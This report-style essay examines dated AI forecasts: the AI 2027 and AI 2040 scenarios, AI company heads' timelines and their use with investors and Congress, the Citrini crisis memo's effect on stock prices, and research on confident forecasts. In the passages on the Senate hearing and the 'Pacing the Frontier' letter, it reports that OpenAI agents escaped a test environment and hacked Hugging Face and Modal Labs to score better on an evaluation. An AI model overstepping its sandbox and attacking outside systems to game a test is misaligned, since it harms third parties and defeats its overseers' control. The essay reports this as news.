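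The writers also used the scenario as a check. If AI kept advancing at 75% of the scenario's pace, an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. This check moved Kokotajlo's date earlier by only a month.

### Whether the date misled people

Critics objected to the scenario's title and to the evidence for its date, which was weaker than readers who trusted the model behind it had assumed. Peter Johnson found that one version of the timelines model relied so heavily on accelerating progress that almost any starting point, even "a sloth with an abacus", led to AGI within a few years. The writers admitted that they had built this part in a "quick-and-dirty way", but they defended the acceleration and said they had relied more on another version. Titotal, a pseudonymous critic, published a longer attack on the model, and Lifland accepted some of its points. Corrections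 to the model were one reason his median moved from 2031 to 2033 that July.

The same episode supports the writers' case for precision, since nobody could have found these faults in a vague warning. The dates also let the writers measure their errors. In August 2026 they calculated that AI was advancing at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, depending on the measure. The section on early 2026, which described AI taking over coding, had held up well. The next section described China merging its AI projects in mid-2026, which had not happened. The writers had also expected the public to become much more concerned about AI, but the survey they had chosen to measure this showed no change.

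Given these results, Marcus's judgement that the scenario was fiction looks too harsh, at least for the period up to mid-2026. The results do not settle the most important question, which is whether AI will go on to improve itself as quickly as it does in the scenario.

### AI 2040 and its date

On 9 July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, which describes what the group thinks governments should do. Alexander contributed to it but was not listed as an author. He describes it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) as a wish list, not a prediction. In the scenario, American leaders make only good choices, while other countries act in their own interests.

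Under the group's plan, the United States and China agree to control the supply of new AI chips together, find existing chips and move them to data centres that both countries can inspect. The group estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips. AI then improves at an agreed pace until the mid-2030s, when the two countries pause once it matches the most gifted people and use those systems to work out how to make more powerful ones safe. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026), the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid work by the mid-2030s.

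The group ended the slowdown after a decade or so because arms control agreements tend to break down, and a country that secretly kept the missing 1.5% of chips might build a dangerous AI in a little over ten years. But the exact year of 2040 is partly a storytelling device. Alexander writes that if the AI systems said they needed until 2100 to be sure of superintelligence, people should give them that long.

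Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* summarized the proposal as "slow everything down" and said the group wanted to delay superintelligence to 2040. Semafor said the proposal read a bit like a fairy tale, but wondered whether a hopeful message might work better than fear. Kokotajlo replied that the aim was careful analysis rather than persuasion.

Specialists gave more varied verdicts, which Zvi Mowshowitz collected on his blog in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called Plan A the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen, but doubted that it would work as written. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found it so implausible that he struggled to know where to begin. Boaz Barak of OpenAI disagreed with parts of it but praised its emphasis on openness. In a discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually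 a deal*, one author conceded that the two governments could make the agreement more authoritarian, but said that rival plans carried the same risk.

Richard Ngo, whom the group had paid to criticise drafts, advised removing every date after the agreement, because the pace after that should depend on the progress of safety research and on what voters want. He feared that many people would hear only that the group recommends handing power to AI by 2040. Mowshowitz disagreed, arguing that a story like this needs dates and that critics would have mocked the group for leaving them out. His argument is a good defence of dates inside the story, where readers can see the reasoning around them, but a weaker defence of a date in the title, which is the only part that many people see.

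On 30 September 2026 Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee about AI agents that escape control. OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, which gave the senators a more immediate reason to hold the hearing than any forecast. Kokotajlo put the chance that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50% (Kokotajlo, 2026, *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*). He asked Congress to make AI companies more open and to redirect computing power away from automating research, which he said took up about half of what OpenAI and Anthropic used. He did not ask for a treaty with China. Senators were split over whether slowing down would hand the lead to China (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*), a worry Vance had raised 16 months earlier.

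## Dates set by the heads of AI companies

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner had both left OpenAI when they published their dates, but the people who run the leading AI companies give dates too. They see new models before outsiders do, decide how much to spend on the next one, and need investors to believe in it. They have used dates in pitches to investors and in advice to the White House, and members of Congress have repeated some of these dates. In 2026 they began asking governments for the means to slow AI down, and those requests relied much less on a particular year.

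### What Anthropic told the White House

Some of these dates are forecasts of what will happen, and others are targets that people have decided to work towards. Someone who both predicts a technology and builds it can easily shift from one to the other.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, mostly makes forecasts. In March 2025, Anthropic (2025) advised the White House on a national plan for AI and wrote that powerful AI systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". It meant systems that would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer as an employee does, work alone on complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

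Anthropic's website stated the date more firmly than its filing, saying "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The filing's "as soon as" marks the early end of a range, while "we expect" gives a central estimate. The website announcement credited the date to Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which said powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might also take much longer. Anthropic dropped these hedges itself, whereas journalists dropped the ones in *AI 2027*. The filing also opened with an unhedged statement that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

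Anthropic used the date to support specific requests to the government. It projected that training a single leading model would take about five gigawatts of power by 2027, and asked for a national target of 50 extra gigawatts for AI by that year. It also wanted the government to stop sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, keep the AI Safety Institute, and tighten the "Diffusion Rule", which limited chip exports to many other countries. The government restricted H20 sales in April 2025 but let them resume that summer. It withdrew the Diffusion Rule in May and kept the institute under a new name. Officials who fully believed Nobel-level AI was two years away would probably have been stricter about chips.

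The forecast has not yet failed. Its deadline is early 2027 in the website's version and the end of 2027 in the filing's. AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem by October 2026, so the mathematical part of the definition seems nearly met, but the requirements for robots and laboratory equipment are harder to judge.

### Hassabis moves closer, Musk moves back

In October 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, put AGI two to three years away, down from the three to five he had given earlier that year. He told the *Wall Street Journal*, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, cautions that other outlets reported longer windows from February, so the size of the change is in dispute.

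Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, has given several dates for when AI will surpass people. He gave the first two in interviews with the *New York Times* and the investor Nicolai Tangen, and the third at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

| Speaker and date | Event | Wait he gave | What that implies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musk, July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than people | Less than five years | By mid-2025 |
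| Musk, April 2024 | AI smarter than the smartest person | Probably one year, at most two | 2025 or early 2026 |
| Musk, January 2026 | AI smarter than any person | By the end of that year or the next | 2026 or 2027 |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost everyone at almost all tasks | Two to three years | 2027 or early 2028 |
| Hassabis, earlier in 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Three to five years | 2029 to 2031 |
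| Hassabis, October 2026 | The same | Two to three years | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Over five and a half years, Musk's latest possible date slipped by about two and a half years. The date was therefore getting closer, but anyone who had planned around his first one would have been years too early.

Hassabis's dates may be later than Amodei's partly because he sets a harder test. He has proposed training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it works out general relativity, as Einstein had by 1915. An AI could do most office work and still fail that test. He also draws a different lesson for policy, arguing in October that "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" and that governments should understand the technology before they write rules. At almost the same time, though, he was reportedly warning of a serious security incident within about two years unless safety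 standards rose.

### OpenAI's two deadlines

On 28 October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the company aimed to have an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal," according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. Altman preferred this goal to a date for AGI because he thought he could define an automated researcher but did not expect to find a definition of AGI that satisfied everyone.

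Reporters turned the target back into a forecast within a day or so. A writer at The Information called it a "very specific prediction". The headline of TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* included the phrase "full-blown AGI researchers by 2028", although Altman had just explained why he was avoiding the term "AGI". OpenAI had encouraged the confusion a little. Bellan (2025), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*, reported that the company was already on track internally for the intern goal, which is a forecast.

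In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met the first deadline. Reporters covering the original livestream mentioned no test that an "intern" had to pass, so OpenAI judged its own result.

OpenAI has since softened the second target. After the company announced its plan to go public, Altman and the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a statement of their goals. As 赵 reports in *OpenAI官宣IPO后，Altman发文阐述“三大目标”*, they kept the automated researcher as a goal but now expected that by March 2028 AI systems and human researchers together would do a large share of OpenAI's research. They wrote that automating everything was not the future they wanted. OpenAI can meet the new target without building a researcher that works alone. Van Lente found at AKZO that a promise turns into a requirement, but in this case the people who made the promise could also change it.

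### Dates for investors

The clearest case of a company using a date to raise money is Anthropic's 2023 pitch to investors. TechCrunch reported that April on documents in which the company said it needed about $1 billion over 18 months to build a model ten times as capable as the strongest then available. It argued that the companies that trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

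Anthropic's pitch puts years on the closing window that Belsunces Gonçalves describes. Anthropic raised $450 million the month after the pitch leaked, and Amazon committed up to $4 billion in September. The documents show that Anthropic expected the argument to persuade investors, but not whether it did. ChatGPT had come out less than five months before the leak, and investors were already looking for rivals to OpenAI.

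The window did not close by the predicted date. In November 2026 Amodei himself wrote that leading American AI companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic had become one of the leaders, so its investors did very well even though the prediction was wrong.

Dates also matter for computing contracts, because a company that wants a data centre in 2028 has to order it years earlier. Altman set out OpenAI's $1.4 trillion computing plan in the same livestream as the two deadlines, and said the automated researchers would run on hundreds of thousands of chips. The target gave the spending a purpose and was easier to believe with so much spending planned.

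Amodei has been more careful with money than with dates. In early 2026, he said on the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* that he was about 90% sure of getting "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years, and had a hunch, closer to 50/50, that it would take one to three. Dwarkesh Patel asked why, if he believed that, Anthropic was not buying far more computing power. Amodei answered that the company would go bankrupt if it bought for the fastest case and revenue came a year late. He treated his forecast as a probability distribution and did not bet the company on the fastest case, whereas Aschenbrenner's fund had no such margin for a bad month.

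By October 2026 Anthropic's computing commitments had reached roughly $800 billion, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. The S-1 is the document that an American company must file before it first sells shares to the public. Mowshowitz's list of the filing's ten most important points includes no date for powerful AI. It does include the company's core plan, "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and its warning that it would lose to rivals if it failed to do so. Giving a date in an S-1 is legally much riskier than giving one in an essay, because shareholders can sue over misleading statements in the filing, and the law that protects forecasts by companies already on the stock market does not cover a first sale of shares.

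### Why people joined

A dated prediction helped draw at least one founder into the field. In his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolated the growth of computing power and predicted that machines would match human intelligence by 2029, a date he has kept. Shane Legg read the book in about 2001 and told Patel in a 2023 interview that it had convinced him that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades, which would eventually make AGI possible. In 2010 he founded DeepMind in London with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman.

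At the end of 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that he was leaving his forecast unchanged. It was a log-normal distribution with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war intervened. A log-normal curve rises quickly and has a long tail of later dates, so the median lies between the two, at about 2027. By 2023 he was describing the forecast more simply as a 50% chance by 2028.

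Kurzweil also co-founded the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on the future of AI. Hassabis and Legg used the 2010 meeting to approach the investor Peter Thiel, who became one of DeepMind's first backers. Hassabis has described the company as a twenty-year project, which put its goal at about 2030. But since childhood he had wanted to build AI that could answer scientific questions, so he probably did not need Kurzweil's date to start the company. Legg's account is better evidence of Kurzweil's influence, because he named the book and what he took from it.

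Amodei (2026), a biologist by training, gives a different reason for his own move in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He writes that he entered AI in 2014 because recent progress had convinced him it would become the best way to speed up medical research. He says Anthropic has since recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom chose it because of one of its responsible practices. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in that practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) suspects that some candidates name a practice to seem a good fit. The same doubt would apply to candidates who said a predicted date had drawn them, though Amodei mentions none.

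### Half of entry-level office jobs

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. This forecast's path into Congress is easier to trace than that of any predicted date for AGI.

In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced a bill to make companies report layoffs caused by AI to the Department of Labor. Hawley justified it by saying that "experts" projected unemployment of 10–20% within five years. He did not name Amodei, but Amodei had given the same range and period six months earlier. This is good evidence that Hawley used the forecast in his argument, but weaker evidence that the bill depended on it, since he had been attacking technology companies for years.

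Lawmakers mostly responded by asking for information. In July 2026 senators from both parties made another effort to get better data on AI and work, and Roll Call's *Lawmakers want better data on AI’s workforce impacts* (2026) reported that experts thought people's tasks might change more than their chances of having a job. Anthropic had asked the White House for better economic statistics in March 2025, two months before Amodei's interview. By June 2026 it also wanted measures such as wage insurance and a larger safety net, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

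In October, Senator Ron Wyden proposed a bill that would let people who lost their jobs draw benefits for 52 weeks, twice as long as before, after a sharp rise in unemployment, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026). The extra weeks would start whenever unemployment rose sharply, so the bill would work equally well if Amodei's forecast were right, late or wrong. The RAND team similarly recommends that agencies tie plans to observable events.

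Many economists think the forecast is failing. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, wrote that he did not see a significant effect of AI on the American labour market (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). In October, experts interviewed for *Big Tech's negative take on AI economic future sparks questions* (Hallas 2026) said that jobs had held up far better than company heads had predicted. But the original window runs until May 2030, and national totals could hide a squeeze on young applicants for some time.

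According to the brokerage news service LongPort, Amodei repeated the forecast in January 2026, again for "the next 1-5 years", which extends the window to January 2031. If he keeps renewing the period, nobody will be able to show that the forecast was wrong.

### A request without a date

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a one-sentence statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". More than 1,200 people had signed by the next day (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 a few days later. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki and Legg, according to SmarterX.

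The signatories gave no year. OpenAI's statement in support, which Mowshowitz reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, placed the need for slowing down "at some point in the future". The request had become urgent because of an accident OpenAI had revealed a week earlier, in which its agents escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face and Modal Labs to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that OpenAI had paused its model training.

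In September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies must slow down because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. By that night, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to Parekh (2026) in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had dissented two days earlier.

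On 30 November Amodei outlined a law based on five principles:

1. companies assess the risks of their models;
2. outsiders test and audit them;
3. independent evaluators work inside the companies;
4. a speed limit prevents AI from improving itself without people;
5. government and industry control the pace of the most advanced work.

Under the fourth principle, a company that has trained a model that advances the frontier would have to wait before using it for research on the next one. Amodei proposed a wait of 60 to 90 days for the law and adopted 14 days at Anthropic as an experiment. The wait starts when a model is ready, so no one has to predict when that will be. Amodei also wanted states to remain free to pass stronger laws in most areas, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

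Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Yet by 4 December members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on advanced AI. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, note that all three would create a regulator able to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. Two of the bills were new that week. Congressional staff can't have written them in the four days after Amodei's essay, so that essay did not cause them, though the July letter and the September essay may have made them easier to propose.

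### Inside knowledge and self-interest

People who take company heads' dates seriously argue that the heads know about results nobody else has seen. This is certainly true of unreleased models. In spring 2026 Anthropic declined to release Mythos publicly because it was too good at finding software flaws, so for a time only insiders could judge how fast the field was moving. OpenAI set the intern deadline while watching its own systems approach the goal, and said it had met the deadline.

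Amodei's forecast about programming is a fair test of a company head's inside knowledge. In March 2025, at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Fifteen months later, he wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was writing "most of the code at major AI companies". He was right about the direction but his date was too early, which matches Todd's finding that company heads' six-month forecasts take six to 18 months to come true. His jobs forecast has been less accurate so far. It depends on how quickly thousands of other employers change, and a company head has no inside knowledge of that.

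Sceptics argue that the company heads who set these dates profit from urgency, and they usually point to timing. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself, days after it had confidentially filed to sell shares and not long after a funding round valued it at close to $1 trillion. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Mark Riedl, a computer scientist at Georgia Tech, said that the big AI companies were "jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". OpenAI announced its deadlines on the day it completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a form of company that can raise money from investors more easily. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei's November essay, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*.

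Timing is weaker evidence than it looks, because these companies raise money so often that almost any announcement falls close to a deal. Amodei also disclosed news in the November essay that would normally worry shareholders. Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment. That delay is a real disadvantage if rivals are only a few months apart. But Mowshowitz interprets the S-1 to mean that Anthropic does not intend to slow down alone for long, and wants rules that bind its competitors too.

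Amodei may have both expected powerful AI by 2027 and known that saying so would help him raise money. The consequences of being wrong differ between his public dates, his contracts and his legal filings, and he has made his boldest claims where those consequences are smallest.

Listing its shares may make Anthropic more careful about predicting dates. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company names Amodei's reputation among the risks to its business, so a badly missed date could hurt its shareholders. Musk's record suggests the penalty for missing a date is small. The first date he predicted passed in mid-2025, and xAI still raised $20 billion in January 2026.

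## The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis and the stock market

Amodei, Altman and Musk meant their dates seriously, as forecasts or as targets. On Sunday 22 February 2026, a small investment research firm published a dated story about AI and told readers at the start that it was not a prediction. The next day the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell 821 points, and many traders and reporters blamed the story. The story probably pushed down some shares, mainly those of payment and delivery companies, but there is much less evidence that it moved the whole market.

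### A memo from June 2028

James van Geelen founded Citrini Research in 2023. According to *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026), it became the top finance newsletter on Substack after early, successful calls on AI and weight-loss drugs. Its post *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini Research, 2026) developed an idea from Alap Shah, an AI entrepreneur and investor. The post is written as a 7,000-word memo to investors dated 30 June 2028. In its scenario, unemployment has just reached 10.2%, and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak.

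| Date in the story | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-2026 | Companies use AI coding tools to replace bought software, or to bargain down its price |
| October 2026 | The software company ServiceNow cuts 15% of its staff |
| Early 2027 | AI agents shop for people, compare every price and avoid card fees |
| Second quarter of 2027 | The economy is in recession |
| September 2027 | The software company Zendesk defaults on a $5 billion loan |
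| November 2027 | The stock market crashes |
| June 2028 | House prices in San Francisco are 11% lower than a year before |

A feedback loop drives these events. Companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on AI, which lets them lay off more. The workers then spend less, so the companies that sell to them lose revenue and cut costs the same way. Most of the fall in spending comes from high earners, because the top tenth account for more than half of consumer spending. In the story, a 2% fall in white-collar jobs cuts non-essential spending by 3–4%. The trouble then spreads to lenders, who had counted on software companies keeping steady revenue and people with mortgages keeping steady salaries.

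"The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" is written to look like financial news. It includes invented headlines credited to Bloomberg, Reuters and the *Financial Times*, with figures such as Mastercard's purchase volume growing 3.4% in the first quarter of 2027, down from 5.9%. It also puts ticker symbols after some company names, which gave worried readers something close to a list of shares to sell.

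They did not claim any of it was likely. The preface says "What follows is a scenario, not a prediction," and near the end they wrote that they were certain some of it would not happen. The post gave no odds. Van Geelen put the chance at 10–15% in a Bloomberg podcast interview later that week, after Monday's trading, according to Spoken Goods' *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario*.

### Monday 23 February

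The post spread within a day. At 12:56 pm on Monday, Sosnick (2026) wrote in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood* that people were naming it as the immediate cause of the stock market's ongoing fall. Sosnick, the chief strategist at Interactive Brokers, had never heard of Citrini and knew the post only from news articles. Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crisis, shared it with the comment "And you think I'm bearish." At least a dozen outlets had covered it by the end of the day, and 16 million people read it on X, according to Linas in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*.

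Shares opened almost flat and rose briefly before falling. Investors had been able to read the post since Sunday and had known about new tariffs since Saturday, so the timing doesn't favour either explanation. The S&P 500 closed down 1.0%, the Nasdaq 1.1% and the Dow 1.7%.

The falls in individual shares are more informative. Most of these figures come from Briefing.com's closing report, *Stock Market Update* (2026).

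| Company | Fall | In the post? | Other news that day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBM | 13.1% | No | Anthropic's tool for updating old software |
| Datadog | 11.3% | No | General fear of AI competition |
| CrowdStrike | 9.8% | No | Anthropic's tool for finding security flaws |
| KKR | 8.9% | Yes | Another lender's limits on withdrawals |
| Capital One | 8.8% | Yes | None specific to it |
| American Express | 7.2% | Yes | None specific to it |
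| DoorDash | 6.6% | Yes | None specific to it |
| Williams-Sonoma | 6.0% | No | Tariffs on imports |
| Mastercard | 5.7% | Yes | None specific to it |
| United Airlines | 5.2% | No | A snowstorm |

Some reporters linked the post to falls in stocks it doesn't mention. Small (2026), in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points*, wrote that many stocks named in the post had "tanked" and went straight on to Datadog, CrowdStrike and IBM, none of which the post mentions. Arender (2026), in *Bearish blog post batters the market*, quoted a former Morgan Stanley analyst's remark that "every stock that got mentioned got mauled" and also included IBM among the examples.

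IBM also distorted the day's most quoted number, the Dow's 821-point fall. The Dow weights companies by share price, and each dollar was worth roughly six points, so IBM's fall of $33.78 took about 200 points off the index, a quarter of the total. American Express, which the post did name, took off about 150. Linas nevertheless wrote that the post "moved the Dow 821 points".

### Tariffs, Anthropic and a nervous market

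On Friday 20 February the Supreme Court struck down many of President Trump's tariffs. He announced a new 10% tariff on imports the same day and raised it to 15% on Saturday. By Monday the European Union had paused approval of its trade deal with the United States. *Stocks drop after Trump ramps up new tariffs* (Choe, 2026), the Associated Press's closing report, attributed the drop to the tariffs and fear of AI competition, and did not mention Citrini. Tariffs explain why shares in retailers that import their goods fell, but not why shares in card companies fell further than those of most such retailers.

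Anthropic's products explain more of the fall in share prices than the post does. IBM's shares fell after Anthropic described how its Claude Code tool could help modernise programs in COBOL, an old language that many banks still depend on and that IBM earns money from supporting. Fears for software companies then spread to the firms that own them or lend to them. Those firms were already under pressure because one of them, Blue Owl, had restricted withdrawals the week before. The post named KKR, but KKR's shares would probably have fallen anyway.

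*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) tries to measure the effect of the COBOL news from 23 to 25 February. Eight companies that maintain old systems lost 6.4% relative to seven large software and infrastructure firms. Sixteen banks, insurers and payment companies that use such systems lost 2.6%. The second loss is hard to attribute to the COBOL news, because cheaper modernisation should help those companies. They include American Express and Capital One, so the study may have picked up some of the effect of Citrini's report.

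The evidence for Citrini's influence is strongest in payment stocks. Briefing.com's report did not name the post, but it attributed the falls in card companies to fear that AI could reduce spending by high earners, which is a central step in the post's scenario. The falls also followed the order in that scenario, where card lenders suffer more than Mastercard, and Mastercard more than Visa. On Monday the two lenders in the table lost 7–9%, Mastercard 5.7% and Visa 4.6%. This pattern suggests that the post had an effect, but lenders would fall further than Visa or Mastercard in any recession scare because they would bear the unpaid debts.

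Investors had been selling shares in companies thought to be threatened by AI for weeks before the post. On 12 February the S&P 500 fell 1.6%, more than it did after the post. The advertising software company AppLovin lost 19.7% that day despite reporting better profits than analysts expected, according to Fortune (2026). Sosnick lists later waves of selling in insurance brokers, wealth managers, property brokers and logistics companies.

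These earlier falls also helped prompt the post. Van Geelen had noticed software, financial technology, private equity and bonds moving in similar directions, and built the scenario to explain why, according to *James van Geelen on His Viral AI Doom Scenario* (2026). According to Oninvest, he described the post as a starting point for investors who were already worried, and said he would not have made it free if he had known how shares would react.

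Most careful accounts partly blamed the post for the market's fall. Fortune (2026) reports that the *Wall Street Journal* called the post "one of the factors". Robert Armstrong of the *Financial Times* thought an expensive market was "looking for an excuse to fall".

### After Monday

On Tuesday the Nasdaq rose 1.1% after Anthropic announced partnerships suggesting that Claude would work with existing software companies instead of displacing them, according to Claims Journal (2026). Among card companies, Capital One was up about 4% by Tuesday afternoon, but Visa and American Express had barely moved and Mastercard was up only 0.5%, according to The Defiant.

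Prices from the following weeks can't show how much of Monday's fall the post caused, because the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February, which gave investors a much larger reason to buy or sell. The S&P 500 was near its record high in July, when Aschenbrenner's fund collapsed, so the broad market did not suffer lasting damage.

### The rebuttals

Flight (2026) replied on Tuesday for Citadel Securities, Ken Griffin's trading firm, in *The 2026 Global Intelligence Crisis*. He pointed out that unemployment was 4.28%, that job advertisements for software engineers had risen 11% in a year, and that the share of people using AI at work every day was stable. These figures undermine any claim that mass displacement had begun. They are weaker evidence against the story, in which advertisements for such jobs fall sharply only at the end of 2026 and the worst losses come in 2027.

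He argued more generally that if companies rushed to replace staff with AI, they would bid up the price of computing until people were cheaper for some tasks. That would slow the loop that the post describes as having "no natural brake". He also expected adoption to follow an S-curve, starting slowly, speeding up and then levelling off, even if AI systems could improve themselves quickly.

Flight's third objection concerned national accounts, where everything an economy produces has a buyer:

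output = consumption + investment + government spending + net exports

Output therefore can't keep growing while total spending collapses. Pierre Yared, the acting chair of the White House Council of Economic Advisers, made the same objection on Tuesday, calling the post "an interesting piece of science fiction" that "violates some of the basic accounting in economics". This is a good reply to the post's idea of "Ghost GDP", meaning output that never circulates through the real economy. But it does not rule out the crash, because in the post's scenario companies spend heavily on data centres while households cut back, and from 2027 output falls as well.

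The economist Paul Krugman argues in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market* that if AI makes goods cheaper, people who keep their jobs will have more money left for other things. He says a slump would follow only if the losers were so deeply in debt that they cut their spending by much more than the winners increased theirs, and he sees no evidence of that. But the second half of *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* is largely about debt, including $2.5 trillion of private lending and $13 trillion of mortgages. Krugman and Citrini therefore disagree mainly about how fragile borrowers are, which is a factual question rather than an accounting one.

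Some economists gave the story partial support. A few compared it to the "Engels' pause", a period of British industrialisation when output per person grew but wages stagnated. In March, *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) modelled a similar chain of events and found that very rapid adoption could cause a crisis, depending on how quickly new kinds of work appeared and how governments responded. It also listed evidence that would count against such a crisis by 2028, such as wages in the most exposed jobs growing at least as fast as the average.

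### The Martians and the memo

Krugman compared the episode to Orson Welles's radio version of *The War of the Worlds*, broadcast on 30 October 1938, which presented a Martian invasion as live news. Announcements during the programme identified it as a play, but by Krugman's account thousands of listeners panicked. He thought the Depression and the approach of war had primed them for bad news, as the tariffs and the prospect of an attack on Iran had primed investors in 2026. Many media historians now believe that newspapers greatly exaggerated the 1938 panic, which makes the comparison more apt, because reporters also exaggerated the effect of Citrini's post.

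In both cases, some of the audience reacted despite a disclaimer, and the story changed as others retold it. On the day stocks fell, Invezz published *Citrini research* (2026) under a headline that the S&P 500 was "to drop 38% from 2026 highs by June 2028". Someone also opened a prediction market on the "Citrini scenario", which requires three of five conditions to be met before July 2028, according to Octagon AI's *Will the Citrini scenario happen?*. Two of the conditions are unemployment above 10% and a fall of more than 30% in the S&P 500, and any deep recession could meet both, with or without AI.

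Investors could have reason to sell even if they thought the scenario was unlikely. If the S&P 500 would fall 38% in the scenario and stay level otherwise, a rise of 2.6 percentage points in the scenario's probability would justify Monday's 1% fall, even if tariffs had no effect. The larger falls are harder to justify this way. If the scenario would halve the value of American Express, the stock's 7.2% drop implies that investors raised the scenario's probability by about 14 percentage points in a day, after reading an essay with no new facts. Some investors probably sold because they expected others to, and the post had identified which companies to watch.

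The reaction is good evidence that a dated story can influence people without claiming to be likely. It also counts against Barkett's view that an obscure writer's claim about AI carries no weight, though Citrini did have a following among investors. But the fictional form may not have been essential. Earlier that month the AI executive Matt Shumer had published a nonfiction essay comparing the moment to the weeks before the Covid pandemic, and Sosnick thought the market had reacted to that too. Nobody tested Citrini's memo against an ordinary research note making the same argument, so we can't tell from the trading how much the invented dates and headlines added.

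## Studies of how people respond to confident and hedged forecasts

In many experiments, psychologists, economists and political scientists have shown people the same forecast in different forms and recorded whom they trust, whose advice they follow or which policies they support. Nobody compared Citrini's memo with a plainer version of the same argument in this way. People in these experiments usually prefer an adviser who sounds sure, but they follow advice slightly more often when it comes with a range. Two researchers varied the date in a forecast about AI and found that it made almost no difference to people's views on policy.

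### Advisers who sound sure

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, showed college students two fictional financial advisers' estimates of the probability that each of several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events that adviser called 70% likely happened. The other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident adviser.

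Confidence made an adviser seem more knowledgeable. In the third experiment, it also affected how many correct calls the students thought the adviser had made. This is a mistake, because if one adviser puts 70% on a stock rising and another puts 95% on it, both are right or both are wrong. Price and Stone call treating confidence as a sign of knowledge the "confidence heuristic". But both of their advisers gave odds, so the experiments show that people prefer strong odds to moderate ones, not that they dislike odds.

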